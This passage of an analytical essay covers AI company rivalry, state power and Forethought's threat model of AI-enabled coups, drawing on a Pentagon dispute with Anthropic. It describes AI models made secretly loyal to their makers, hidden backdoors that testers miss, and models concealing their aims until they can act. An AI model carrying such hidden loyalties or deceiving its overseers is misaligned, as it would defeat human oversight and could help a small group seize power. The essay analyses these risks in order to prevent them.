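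Secret loyalty is the risk most relevant to company leaders. If AI did nearly all of a company's research, its chief executive could direct the AI to make later models loyal to him without any employee finding out. Some of those models might eventually control military equipment. A company with exclusive access to the best AI might instead hack into the state's armed systems. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Wiblin (2025) and a Forethought researcher discuss a third possibility, that a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. Unlike the East India Company's private army, such a force might not need tens of thousands of paid soldiers.

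All of this requires AI much more capable than today's, as Forethought admits, and some of it requires governments to trust that AI with weapons. It also assumes that testers would miss a hidden loyalty, which they might well do if the company's AI was much better than theirs. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. The Pentagon had a related worry about Claude, which Michael described in his memorandum as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of the kind, but that doesn't rule out hidden biases or backdoors in any of them.

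One of Forethought's remedies is for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. Suppose four companies each supply the AI for a quarter of an army's robots. If one company's AI were secretly loyal to its maker, the robots it controlled would still face the other three quarters. (Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, but in those cases the plotters could keep the remaining forces from intervening.) Competition between AI companies therefore protects the state, as long as no company is far ahead. The Pentagon weakened this protection a little when it excluded one of its suppliers.

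Forethought worries as much about presidents as about chief executives, and it recommends that AI companies put rules against helping with coups into their contracts with governments. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans is roughly such a rule. Hegseth saw it as a company trying to control the army, but by Forethought's reasoning it would help prevent the misuse of an army. Both views are partly right, because any limit on what a government can do with AI also limits a government that means well.

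But it matters who sets the limit, and Amodei's June proposals would move some of that authority from companies to the law. He suggested that a court or legal review panel might hold the off switch for autonomous weapons, and that the law should ban their use against Americans at home.

### When companies would resemble rival states

Companies are in the position of rival states if they expect nobody to be both able and willing to restrain the winner. The state might be unable to because the winner's AI outmatched the state's, or unwilling because its officials had come to depend on the winner or to take its advice on everything. Neither is true of any American company today. But companies plan for the future, when the courts may no longer be able to restrain the winner.

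Trust in the state could therefore change how companies behave now. The reasonable person imagined earlier put the chance of a rival's final victory at about 2%, assuming that governments would stop a potential winner 70% of the time. If governments succeeded 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.3%. The fearful company, which would pay a trillion dollars to prevent such a victory, would then value cutting that chance by a tenth at only about $300 million, much less than the $5 billion in profit it expected from its risky model. It would behave much like any other firm, and a fine would deter it.

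A strong state reassures a company only if it is also impartial. A company that thought the government favoured its rival would have more to fear from a strong government than from a weak one. The California court found that officials had punished Anthropic for its opinions, so Anthropic may reasonably doubt whether the government would protect it from a better-connected competitor.

Companies that answer to different states have no common authority. Anthropic can't take the Chinese developer Moonshot to a court whose orders both would have to obey. These two companies resemble rival states more than Anthropic and OpenAI do, but mainly because each has its own state behind it, with an army. If they became dangerous to each other, the American and Chinese governments would probably do the fighting.

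If a state does step in, its effect on the contest depends on its role. A government that enforced the same limits on every company, and could verify compliance, would remove much of the fear and leave them competing for sales. A government that acts as a powerful customer gives them something new to compete for. After OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon, Amodei reportedly told his staff that the safety measures in it were "safety theater". Meanwhile, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and one would not expect citizens of a hostile state to support its rival in this way.

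A government could also take the companies over. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalisation among the risks to investors. Nationalisation would end the rivalry between American companies, but officials and generals would have reason to compete for control of the single remaining project, and China would have more reason to fear it. Forethought advises against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers, because it would give very few people control of the most capable AI. The British state's takeover of the East India Company's territories in 1858 similarly changed who ruled without giving Indians a say, and the Crown governed India until 1947.
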